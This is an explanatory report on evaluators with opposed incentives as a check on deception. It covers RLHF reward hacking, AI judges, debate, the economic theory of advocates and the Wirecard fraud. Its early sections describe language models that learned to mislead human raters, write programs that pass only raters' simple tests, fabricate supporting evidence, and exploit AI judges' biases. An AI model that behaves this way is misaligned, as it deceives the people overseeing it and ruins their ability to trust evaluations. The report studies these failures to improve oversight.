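# Evaluators with opposed incentives as a check on deception

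## Cooperative, independent and opposed evaluators

An evaluator with opposed incentives is a person, organisation or machine that gains when the thing it evaluates turns out to have a flaw. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so they can earn money by discovering something bad about the company before other investors do. A lawyer who cross-examines the other side's witness also has opposed incentives, as does a bug bounty hunter, an outside programmer whom a company pays for each security hole they find.

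AI safety researchers are interested in such evaluators because developers train and test AI systems partly on approval. People or other AI systems rate a system's answers, and the ratings shape how that system behaves afterwards. A system can earn approval with good answers or with answers that only look good, and the latter mislead its evaluators, whether or not anybody meant them to.

### Evaluators and judges

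A cooperative rater gains nothing by finding a flaw and scores what they are given in good faith. Most people who rate chatbot answers for a living are cooperative raters, and so is a colleague who reads a draft as a favour. An independent evaluator's pay does not depend on the verdict. A person can be both, but an auditor who hopes the client will renew the contract may work in good faith and still have something to lose by finding a flaw.

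An opposed evaluator gains when a flaw comes to light, or when people come to believe there is one. For example, a share price can fall after a false report as well as a true one. Opposed incentives are meant to give evaluators a reason to look for flaws, whereas independence only removes a reason to overlook them.

In ordinary approval training, the same rater examines an answer and gives the verdict on it, as a score. With an opposed evaluator, a critic examines a proposer's answer for flaws, and a separate judge hears the critic's objections and decides whether the alleged flaws are real. The judge can be a person, court, market or model. In a trial, the court decides whether the lawyers' allegations are true. When a short seller publishes a report, other investors judge it by selling their shares or keeping them.

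An evaluation can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real flaw that the evaluation passes. A false alarm is an alleged flaw that is not real but that the judge accepts. Counting either of them requires ground truth, a fact established by some check that does not rely on the judge's impression, such as running a program or looking in an answer key. (Papers on AI judges often use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepts. In the terms used here, that is a miss.)

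One kind of error is easy to eliminate by allowing more of the other. Suppose that 100 answers out of 1,000 are wrong. If a critic objects to all 1,000 and the judge believes every objection, there are no misses but 900 false alarms. These results depend as much on the judge as on the critic. A judge who rejects an invented objection prevents a false alarm, with only some time wasted, but one who rejects a sound objection lets the flaw through, which counts as a miss however good the critic was.

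### Training on approval

The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, often by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think RLAIF could become the dominant method for tasks without an answer key. Where an answer key exists, developers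 can train on correctness directly.

Approval is a useful proxy for quality because the two often go together, but they are not the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Bias covers features the judge rewards regardless of quality, such as length or flattery. Training pushes up the total score. A model can't exploit noise, because noise is inconsistent, but it can exploit a consistent bias to raise its score while true quality stays flat or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and judge hacking is the kind that exploits a judge's biases. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. A model that hacks its reward does get better at what the reward model measures, but the reward model measures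 quality imperfectly.

Training on a proxy usually helps at first. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a fixed reward model stand in for human opinion, so that they could see "true" quality throughout an experiment. Quality rose with the square root of K and later declined, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend that result by proving a ceiling on the gain in true quality, under simplified assumptions:

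gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the chance that any one answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation no longer raises the maximum attainable gain, although the proxy score may keep rising. More data raises the maximum very slowly. Where data is the limit, doubling the attainable gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theorem also assumes that raters' mistakes are random. If the raters all favour long answers, more ratings only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly.

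### Human raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained in this way would fool both the reward model and people. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. As ground truth, they used answers agreed on by readers without a time limit for the first task, and an average of 34 tests per problem for the second.

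They hired 35people through the freelance platform Upwork to rate the answers to questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to rate the programs. Raters had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose in all three set-ups. The miss rates below cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

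| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness does not explain these figures. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts and earned nothing extra for approving. Those judging the questions earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, while those judging the programs could earn $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident mistake. The program raters also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540.

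In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 tests, all of them simple. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model during training for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The trained model then fooled raters with faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater thought of. Training also made the programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. When answering questions, the model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

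Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passages. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which in 86 to 88% of cases was too little to settle the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking did not return when they cut the text again and kept the other changes, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.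 Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The objection applies more to the training than to the raters. People with the passage at hand approved far more wrong answers from a model whose reward could only measure plausibility. The study is therefore still good evidence that a model trained to sound right can fool careful people, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from a different set-up. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

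### An AI judge that approved wrong answers

In July 2026 Zhou reported an experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, with an AI judge in place of the human raters. A Qwen3 model answered each training question four times and then judged its own answers without the answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Over two rounds of this self-play, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy, measured against the answer key, stayed at 0.20.

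An accuracy of 0.20 is very low for such easy problems. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning, which makes the setting somewhat artificial and leaves many wrong answers for a judge to accept. The effect was also not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the procedure with a model from Google's Gemma family, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

Where it did occur, it was hard to remove. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Instructing the judge to recompute the answer left its miss rate at 0.719, but making it write down its own answer before comparing that with the one under review lowered the rate to 0.012. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a related test on programming, it made the smallest judge worse,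 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much the same pattern with judges that stayed fixed while another model trained against them. The results below are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Judge in Wang's experiment | Answers accepted, start to end | True accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.43 |
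| 3 billion parameters | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.59 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the model had room to improve. Stronger judges were harder to fool, but even the strongest of these three missed simple errors. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31, and the judge accepted that answer.

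### The case for an opponent

Adding up three numbers again would have exposed that mistake, and a few harder tests might have exposed many of the faulty programs. This report tests the proposal to use evaluators who profit from finding flaws, on the theory that such a person or model will look where a cooperative rater does not. Economists have studied formally when it is worth paying people to find faults, and AI researchers have built the idea into debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate has most to offer when the judge cannot solve the problem alone, since a judge who can solve it can use Zhou's simpler remedy.

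Whether the opponent finds more real flaws is an open question in each new setting. An incentive to find flaws helps little if the evaluator can't detect them. The judges on Zhou's panel came from three different families but still overlooked many of the same errors, and an opponent with the same blind spots would overlook them too, however large the reward.

The opponent also needs a check against inventing flaws, because an opponent who gains whenever the judge believes an objection can benefit from persuasive objections whether or not they are true. The biases that lead a judge to accept a wrong answer can also lead the judge to reject a right one. Kenton and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials, when an AI critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and was soon winning on almost every problem.

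## The economic theory of paying people to find faults

In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) asked why societies that want good decisions give people one-sided jobs instead of telling everyone to pursue the common good. Nobody expects a defence lawyer, for example, to volunteer facts that would hurt the client, or a ministry of industry to speak up for the environment. Part of the answer, which Tirole worked out with Mathias Dewatripont, is that evidence takes effort to find, and it can cost less to motivate two partisans to look for it than one neutral person.

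### One investigator or two advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave the argument its standard form. A judge chooses between policy A, policy B and the status quo. In one of Tirole's examples, A is more nuclear power and B is more coal. An investigator who looks for evidence in favour of one policy bears a private cost K and finds something with probability x. If the evidence supports only one policy, the judge adopts that policy. If it supports both or neither, the judge keeps the status quo.

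*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the remaining assumptions. The judge can't observe how hard anyone searches. The judge sees the evidence but can't write a contract that depends on it, so pay depends only on the decision. Pay can't be negative, and nobody can forge or conceal evidence. The probability x is the chance that there is something to find, multiplied by the chance that a search finds it.

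Suppose that each search costs 12 and succeeds 40% of the time, and that a single neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the judge adopts A or B. An investigator who searches both sides finds evidence for exactly one policy 48% of the time, for both 16% of the time and for neither 36% of the time. Only the first outcome earns the reward, because conflicting evidence leads to the same decision as no evidence.

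| What the neutral investigator searches | Chance of earning the reward | Expected gain if the reward is 50 | Expected gain if the reward is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One side | 40% | 8 | 48 |
| Both sides | 48% | 0 | 48 |

The second search costs as much as the first but raises the chance of payment by only 8 percentage points, because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels the first find. With a reward of 50, the investigator therefore searches one side and stops. If that side is nuclear power, the judge adopts it in 16% of all cases even though a second search would have produced an equally good case for coal. In another 24%, the judge keeps the status quo even though a second search would have supported coal.

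The reward must reach K/[x(1 − 2x)], which is 150 here, before searching both sides is as attractive as searching one. The required reward grows without limit as x approaches one half. Beyond that point no reward is large enough, because a second search no longer makes payment more likely. An investigator who can look at one side first is even harder to motivate, because once they have found evidence for nuclear power, looking into coal can only put the reward at risk.

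Suppose the judge instead hires two advocates and pays one only if A wins and the other only if B wins. Each earns the reward when their search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A reward of 50 just covers the cost of searching, since 24% of 50 is 12. The general formula for this reward is K/[x(1 − x)]. On average the judge pays 24 in total, which equals the cost of two searches, whereas the neutral investigator would cost 72 for the same work. The advocates are cheaper because evidence for an advocate's own side never reduces that advocate's pay.

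This advantage comes from basing pay on the judge's decision. If the judge could pay directly for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would have no reason to avoid conflicting evidence. Tirole thought such contracts were often impractical because useful evidence is hard to describe in advance, but he admitted to overstating the point, since people also build reputations for making a good case. Bug bounties come close to paying directly for evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided, and also concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

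The ban on forgery matters more. An advocate who could invent convincing evidence for less than 12 would never search. Concealment does little harm between advocates, because each looks only for evidence they want to show. But a neutral investigator who found evidence on both sides could hide the evidence for one side and collect the reward.

Beniers and colleagues also considered whether the advocates should search at the same time or in turn. If both search at the same time over two rounds, one may find evidence in the first round. The other can then at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless the judge pays for that outcome too. But an advocate can sometimes collect that payment without doing anything. The judge pays less by letting one side present its case and then hiring the other to attack it, with a reward that depends on what the first side found. In the example,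 an advocate who answers a proven case for nuclear power needs a reward of 30 for restoring the status quo, because the search costs 12 and succeeds 40% of the time. The main drawback of having a critic follow a proposer in this way is delay.

### Opponents who already know the truth

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates start out ignorant, but an older line of research begins with parties who already know the facts and choose what to reveal. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated judge who knows what evidence could exist, and what each party wants, may not need competition, because such a judge treats silence as a bad sign. A seller who won't show the inspection report probably has a bad one, so sellers with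 good reports show them, then sellers with fairly good reports do, and so on down.

Competition helps a naive judge, who takes evidence at face value, only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a workshop owner lost goods worth $60,000 in a fire. The owner shows the judge invoices for $80,000 and doesn't mention that $20,000 of the stock survived. A naive judge would award $80,000, but the insurer knows about the surviving stock and can prove it. The insurer gains by correcting any estimate that is too high, and the owner gains by correcting any that is too low. Once all the evidence is out, neither can move the judge away from $60,000. The judge doesn't need to know what documents exist or who is hiding something.

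This works because each party can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. Both also know the truth from the start and can prove it without effort or expense. These are strong assumptions to make about a critic. In the experiments on AI judges described earlier, the difficulty was that nobody had noticed the mistake, so nobody could reveal it.

Often neither side can prove its case, and the judge has to decide what to infer from their silence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a judge who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone, and proved that hearing the parties is strictly better even if the lone judge is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof well, which lets the judge learn from a contest that looks inconclusive.

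Silence from both parties can be evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, the manufacturer can prove so 90% of the time. If it is faulty, a critic can prove so 30% of the time. Both therefore stay silent 10% of the time when the machine is safe and 70% of the time when it is faulty, so if neither offers proof, the chance of a fault is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. The judge should rule against the manufacturer, who would probably have had proof if the machine were safe. A judge who investigated alone and found no proof could not draw the same conclusion if the investigation was equally likely to fail whether the machine was safe or faulty. Here too, the parties must be unable to forge evidence. If the manufacturer could print a false safety certificate, it would almost always present one, whether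 or not the machine was safe.

### Does competition always bring out more information?

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, gave the most general argument for competition. In their model, parties who don't yet know the truth choose which tests to run, and the judge sees the results. Any party can add information to what the others provide, but can't take any away. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that the judge never ends up with strictly less information when parties stop colluding, when more parties join, or when their interests diverge further. When two parties want exactly opposite things, the judge learns the full truth, given a further technical condition on how much each party gains as the judge's belief changes.

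However, the tests in this model cost nothing, and each party can run any test it likes. Competition may also change the kind of information the judge gets, not just the amount. A car buyer who used to learn about the brakes might now learn about the engine instead, and be worse off if the brakes matter more. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledged that a judge can lose from competition in such cases.

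Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a related model on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a student acting as judge guessed its colour. Another student, the sender, earned money whenever the judge guessed red. The sender could use a detector that always reported the true colour, one that reported a blue ball as red 20% of the time, or none. The judge knew which detector the sender had picked. Senders picked the noisy detector 66% of the time, and judges guessed correctly 86% of the time.

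In a second version, a rival who earned money when the judge guessed blue could respond with another detector. Correct guesses rose to 93%. In theory they should have reached 100%, because the first sender would expect the rival to counter a noisy report and so would switch to the accurate detector, but most first senders did not switch. About 73% of the improvement in information came from the rival's own reports, and only 27% came from first senders being more open. The rivals and judges made enough mistakes that the first sender earned as much with the noisy detector as with the accurate one. An opponent can therefore be useful without deterring anyone, but how well it deters depends on how reliably the opponent and the judge respond.

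Wu and Ye also describe an experiment by Sheth (2019) whose judges are closer to Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge. People in such experiments tend to be too optimistic about what a party leaves out. Sheth found that competition led to more disclosure and better outcomes for the judges, though they became little better at interpreting omissions.

### When a rival weakens the incentive to search

When searching for evidence is expensive, adding an opponent can backfire. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who want to move a judge's belief in some direction and pay to gather evidence, which they can then conceal but not falsify. They found that each expert searches less when another is present, even if the two want opposite things.

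Suppose an expert could find evidence that would make the judge 70% confident that a product is faulty. If the expert doesn't search and says nothing, the judge puts the chance of a fault at 30%, which is 40 percentage points lower. Now suppose the manufacturer has its own expert. If the product looks faulty, this second expert will often find nothing good to report, and the judge will notice. On average, this raises the judge's estimate of the chance of a fault, say to 45%. The first expert now loses only 25 percentage points by not searching, so the search may no longer be worth the effort. Kartik and colleagues concluded that a judge may prefer one well-informed biased expert to several who have each done less work.

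This result doesn't contradict Dewatripont and Tirole, whose judge sets the rewards in advance and can raise them until both advocates search. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the experts already have a stake in what the judge believes, and the judge can't change that stake. The result also relies heavily on the assumption that an expert's gain is proportional to the change in the judge's belief. An expert who needs to push the judge past a fixed threshold, such as the standard of proof in a trial, may behave differently.

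*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) showed why forcing experts to disclose everything they find can destroy their motive to search. If a search is as likely to raise the judge's belief from 50% to 70% as to lower it to 30%, an expert who has to report either result gains nothing on average and won't spend money or effort on it. Being free to hide bad results makes searching worthwhile, and the judge may learn more overall.

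In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey ran a laboratory test of the incentive to search for evidence. In their model, two adversaries pay for evidence that everyone can see, each hoping it will sway a decision their way. In theory, if searching becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. The participants behaved roughly this way, searching more when their own costs were low and when their adversary's costs were high, which fits the idea that a strong rival reduces one's own effort.

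Participants made mistakes in 15% of their choices, and the rate of searching too much (39%) was much higher than the rate of searching too little (8%). They showed little sign of learning over 40 matches. So people with opposed interests respond to costs much as economists expect, but with some bias towards searching too much. Since the evidence was public, the experiment has no bearing on how often people would hide or invent it.

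The cost of presenting evidence matters as well as the cost of finding it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses parties who may already hold evidence. If neither disclosing nor hiding evidence costs anything, the presence of other parties doesn't change what each one discloses. If disclosure is expensive, for example because lawyers must sort and redact documents, each party discloses less when others are present. Adding a party, even an opposed one, can leave the judge worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen say this qualifies Shin's case for adversarial procedures.

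Penalties for concealment reverse the effect. Each party then discloses more when others are present, and the judge always gains from an additional party. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Whether critics can help keep an organisation honest therefore depends partly on whether it loses something by hiding its records or by handing them over.

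### When the parties can lie

All of these results assume that evidence can't be forged, but in practice opposed evaluators can exaggerate, quote selectively or make things up. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed parties with opposed interests who can lie, but lying has a downside, such as effort, legal risk or lost reputation, that grows with the size of the lie. The judge would learn nothing from them if lying had no downside, and everything if lying were impossible.

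In between, the model has equilibria in which the judge always makes the right choice. Vaccari rejected them as implausible because they require the judge to interpret an unexpected report as a party deliberately damaging its own case. If the judge has more sensible beliefs, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. Even with two equally informed opponents, the judge then sometimes discovers the truth and sometimes makes the wrong choice.

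No party tells a lie that costs more than winning is worth, which limits how far each will exaggerate. When the two parties are evenly matched and each further step away from the truth costs more than the last, large lies are more common than small ones, because the judge can't tell who is lying and sides with whoever makes the more extreme report. Vaccari also found that raising the cost of lying for one party leads the other to reveal more, so a penalty can improve the behaviour of people who don't face it.

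### Searching or bluffing

The following calculation is this report's own illustration of the choice that faces an opposed evaluator. Suppose that the evaluator earns a reward if the judge accepts an accusation and pays a penalty if the judge rejects it. If the judge always recognises a real flaw, searching pays when

(chance of a flaw) × (chance of finding it) × reward > cost of searching

The first two terms multiplied together are Dewatripont and Tirole's x. Bluffing means alleging a flaw without having found one. If s is the chance that the judge accepts a false accusation, bluffing pays when

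s × reward > (1 − s) × penalty

With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 25, bluffing pays once s, the share of false accusations the judge accepts, exceeds 25/125, or 20%. Suppose one answer in ten has a flaw and a search finds half of the flaws. A search is then worth 5 on average, and a careful evaluator will search only if it costs less than that. If the judge accepts 30% of false accusations, a bluff is worth 30 − 17.5 = 12.5 on average and requires no search. The option to bluff also makes honest work less attractive, because finding a real flaw earns only 87.5 more than inventing one.

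Raising the reward to encourage searching also encourages bluffing. With a reward of 200 and the same penalty, bluffing pays once s exceeds about 11%. Increasing the penalty to 100 while leaving the reward at 100 raises the threshold for bluffing to 50%, but this can discourage honest evaluators if the judge sometimes rejects true accusations. If the judge accepts only 80% of them, finding a real flaw is worth an average of 80 − 20 = 60, and a search is worth 3 instead of 5. At a penalty of 400, finding a real flaw is worth nothing on average, so an honest evaluator has no reason to search.

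## Wirecard: short sellers against auditors and a regulator

Wirecard was a German payments company that handled card purchases for shops and websites. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. Critics, some of them short sellers, had accused it of false accounting on and off since 2008. Its auditor, the accounting firm EY, kept approving its accounts, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, repeatedly investigated the critics.

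Wirecard is an example picked because the critics turned out to be right. It can't show how often short sellers are right, since companies that survive a false accusation rarely get an official inquiry. But the inquiries into Wirecard make it possible to follow one accusation from first suspicion to proof and see who contributed what.

### How a short sale works

An investor who expects a share price to fall can borrow shares for a fee and sell them at today's price. The investor later buys the same number of shares and returns them to the lender. If the price has fallen, the investor keeps the difference.

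Waiting for the price to fall costs money. The short seller pays a borrowing fee for as long as the position is open and owes the lender any dividends. The short seller also leaves collateral with a broker and must add to it whenever the share price rises. If the short seller runs out of money, the broker buys the shares back at the current price, which makes the loss final. The gain can't exceed the original sale price, because a share can't be worth less than nothing, but the possible loss has no limit.

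*The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021) follows Wirecard's share price through the whole affair, and the price history shows how much timing matters to short sellers. On 24 February 2016 the price fell from €42 to €33 after a hostile report came out. Anyone who had sold short beforehand and bought back that day made €9 a share. An investor who sold short at €33, convinced that the company was worthless, would have been down €134 a share on paper by January 2019, when the price was €167. At the end of April 2020, eight weeks before the insolvency, the price was €98 and the investor would still have been down €65 a share.

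A short seller who held on until the price fell to €3.50 would have made €29.50 a share before costs. If the borrowing fee was 5% a year and the share price averaged €100 (both assumptions), the fee would have come to about €22 a share over four years and four months, so a correct bet would have earned less than €8 a share.

The calculation at the end of the previous section left out this cost. A short seller pays to find a flaw, then keeps paying every month until other investors agree that it exists. A short seller can therefore do worse with a true accusation that nobody believes than with a false one that people believe for a day.

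### A business that existed on paper

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require the companies that process payments to be financial institutions or to work with one. Wirecard owned a bank with a European licence. It had no licence in parts of Asia and elsewhere, so it said it signed up merchants there and left the processing to local partners, known as third-party acquirers. Other payment companies have similar arrangements.

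According to Munich prosecutors, Wirecard's managers invented billions of euros of revenue and booked it mainly through three such partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. To explain where the supposed proceeds went, Wirecard said the partners had paid them into escrow accounts, which a trustee managed for both sides, partly as security against refunds and defaults. The money could then appear in Wirecard's books as cash without reaching an account that Wirecard controlled. An auditor would see only documents, such as a statement confirming the balance.

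The accounting firm KPMG later examined the years 2016 to 2018. Jakubeit reports that KPMG traced only €85 million in payments from the three partners to Wirecard's subsidiaries, while Wirecard had provided the partners with about €250 million in credit. Another €1 billion or so was supposedly in escrow accounts in the Philippines.

Wirecard's published accounts showed only totals for the whole group, so outsiders could not see how the operations outside the suspect Asian business were doing. After the collapse, the insolvency administrator calculated that those operations had lost €740 million before tax between 2015 and early 2020. Over the same period, the group had reported profits of €1.9 billion.

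EY gave the accounts for every year from 2009 to 2018 an unqualified opinion, which means that it had no objections. It had access to the company's records and a duty to check them, but nothing to gain from finding a fraud, and its fee came from the company it was auditing. (Some reformers want somebody else to pay auditors.)

### Early critics, 2008 to 2018

In 2008, representatives of an association of small shareholders accused Wirecard of manipulating its balance sheet. It later emerged that they had bet that the share price would fall. Wirecard responded with a special report by EY, which then became its auditor.

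The *Financial Times* (FT) began a series of articles about Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. Its reporter Dan McCrum asked why sums that appeared in the group's balance sheet seemed to be missing from the accounts of individual subsidiaries. In November the FT wrote about a group of Indian payment businesses that Wirecard was buying for about €330 million. The main assets had been worth €46 million on paper a year earlier.

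An unknown organisation called Zatarra Research & Investigations published the hostile report of February 2016. Over about 100 pages, its anonymous authors accused Wirecard of fraud, corruption, money laundering, involvement in illegal gambling and overpaying for acquisitions. They set a target price of €0.00 per share. Wirecard called the report "wholly untrue".

BaFin opened an investigation into the traders who had profited. It told the finance ministry that the suspects were mainly Israeli and British citizens and might belong to an "insider ring". In May 2016 BaFin filed criminal charges for market manipulation. The Munich prosecutors agreed in December 2018 and sought a penalty against the short seller Fraser Perring, whom they had identified as the report's publisher. A court closed the case as a less serious one in 2020, shortly before Wirecard collapsed.

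In Germany, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) had the first responsibility for finding out whether the accusations were true. It was a private body with 15 employees and a budget of €6 million a year, and it relied partly on the cooperation of the companies it examined. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the German response at the European Commission's request. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what FREP did. According to the review, FREP was already examining Wirecard's accounts for 2014, which it had selected by rotation, when Zatarra's report appeared. BaFin sent FREP a press article about the allegations. In September 2016 a whistle-blower wrote to FREP about the same gap in the subsidiaries' accounts that the FT had noticed.

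FREP closed its examination three months later and found no sign of incorrect accounting. When the German magazine *Manager Magazin* returned to the subject in February 2017, BaFin asked FREP whether the article changed that conclusion. FREP replied that it had already taken the information into account. ESMA concluded that FREP should have been more sceptical and picked Wirecard for another examination between 2016 and 2018. Wirecard's share price more than doubled in 2017, and in September 2018 the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading companies.

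### The ban on new short positions

On 30 January 2019 the FT reported, with information from a whistle-blower, that a Wirecard employee in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts. The share price dropped from €167 to €108 within two days. About a week later, the Singapore police raided Wirecard's offices.

BaFin opened another investigation into market manipulation on 1 February. On 15 February it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, but did not announce this. On 18 February it banned investors from opening or enlarging net short positions in Wirecard for two months.

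BaFin gave several reasons in its order. Wirecard's share price had fallen sharply and was unstable. Short positions had grown since 1 February, and faster since 7 February. Many of the holders were abroad, and some positions were too small to require reporting. BaFin also wrote that Wirecard had suffered "short attacks" in 2008 and 2016, followed and helped by negative press reports. It saw a risk that the uncertainty would "escalate into general market uncertainty". It did not say that the FT's articles were wrong.

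Another reason became public through the special committee that the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up in October 2020. In early 2019 a lawyer for Wirecard told the Munich prosecutors that journalists from the news agency Bloomberg had demanded €6 million, threatening to join the FT in its negative reporting. The lawyer had no credible witness. The prosecutors passed the story on to BaFin, apparently without trying to check it, and BaFin seems to have relied on it heavily. Jakubeit concludes that Wirecard probably made it up.

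The ban was easier to defend at the time than it is now. In both of the earlier episodes, people had bet against the shares before the accusations came out. The prosecutors had endorsed BaFin's view of the Zatarra affair only two months before, and ESMA approved the ban. But Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told BaFin beforehand that it saw no danger to the wider market. The ban also affected what other investors believed, because they could see that BaFin had acted against the short sellers but did not know that it had ordered an examination of Wirecard. Jakubeit thinks that people who bought shares during the ban probably paid too much for them.

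On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers. This is harder to defend, because prosecutors in Singapore had by then announced that they were investigating eight Wirecard subsidiaries, so BaFin could see that the FT's central report was accurate. BaFin could still suspect the journalists of timing their articles to suit the short sellers, but such timing would not have made the articles false. Wirecard had already sued the FT in March. The lawsuit and the complaint increased the risk of making a true accusation, much as a large enough penalty made honest searching worthless in the earlier calculation.

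### How the missing money came to light

The FT continued its reporting, and on 24 April 2019 it published figures from internal documents indicating that in 2016 three partners had produced more than half of Wirecard's revenue and 95% of its operating profit before depreciation. The next day Wirecard released its 2018 accounts, with another unqualified opinion from EY.

Reporters who visited the partners found that one had a largely unstaffed suite in Dubai and another shared an office in Manila with a bus tour company. In October the FT published an internal list of 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through one of the partners, Al Alam Solutions. It contacted the clients and found that eight had closed down before the period in question and 15 had never heard of Al Alam.

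Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG that month to investigate the allegations, and FREP decided to wait for the result. KPMG is said to have assigned about 40 people, at a cost of about €10 million, while the FT reported that FREP had a single investigator on the case.

KPMG published its findings on 28 April 2020. It could not verify that most of the profits from the partner business between 2016 and 2018 existed, because Wirecard had not supplied the bank confirmations. Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. But the lack of proof was itself evidence, as silence is for the judge in Shin's model, because a company with €1 billion in the bank should be able to prove it within days, and Wirecard had failed to do so in six months. Investors gave this evidence only some weight, and the share price fell by about a quarter.

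EY then asked the banks in the Philippines directly, which it could have done years earlier. On 16 June it told Wirecard that the banks said the confirmations for €1.9 billion were forgeries. Wirecard postponed its annual report two days later, and its shares lost about 60% within minutes.

### What the short sellers contributed

ESMA ranks the main allegations by their importance to the collapse: the partner business, the Indian acquisitions, the contracts in Singapore and, last, money laundering. Zatarra's best-known charges were therefore among the less important ones. Money laundering also suggests real customers with something to hide, whereas the prosecutors say that much of Wirecard's business had no customers. Zatarra was right about the Indian acquisitions, but the FT had questioned them three months earlier. Its target price of zero was also right, though anyone who acted on it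 in 2016 had to wait more than four years.

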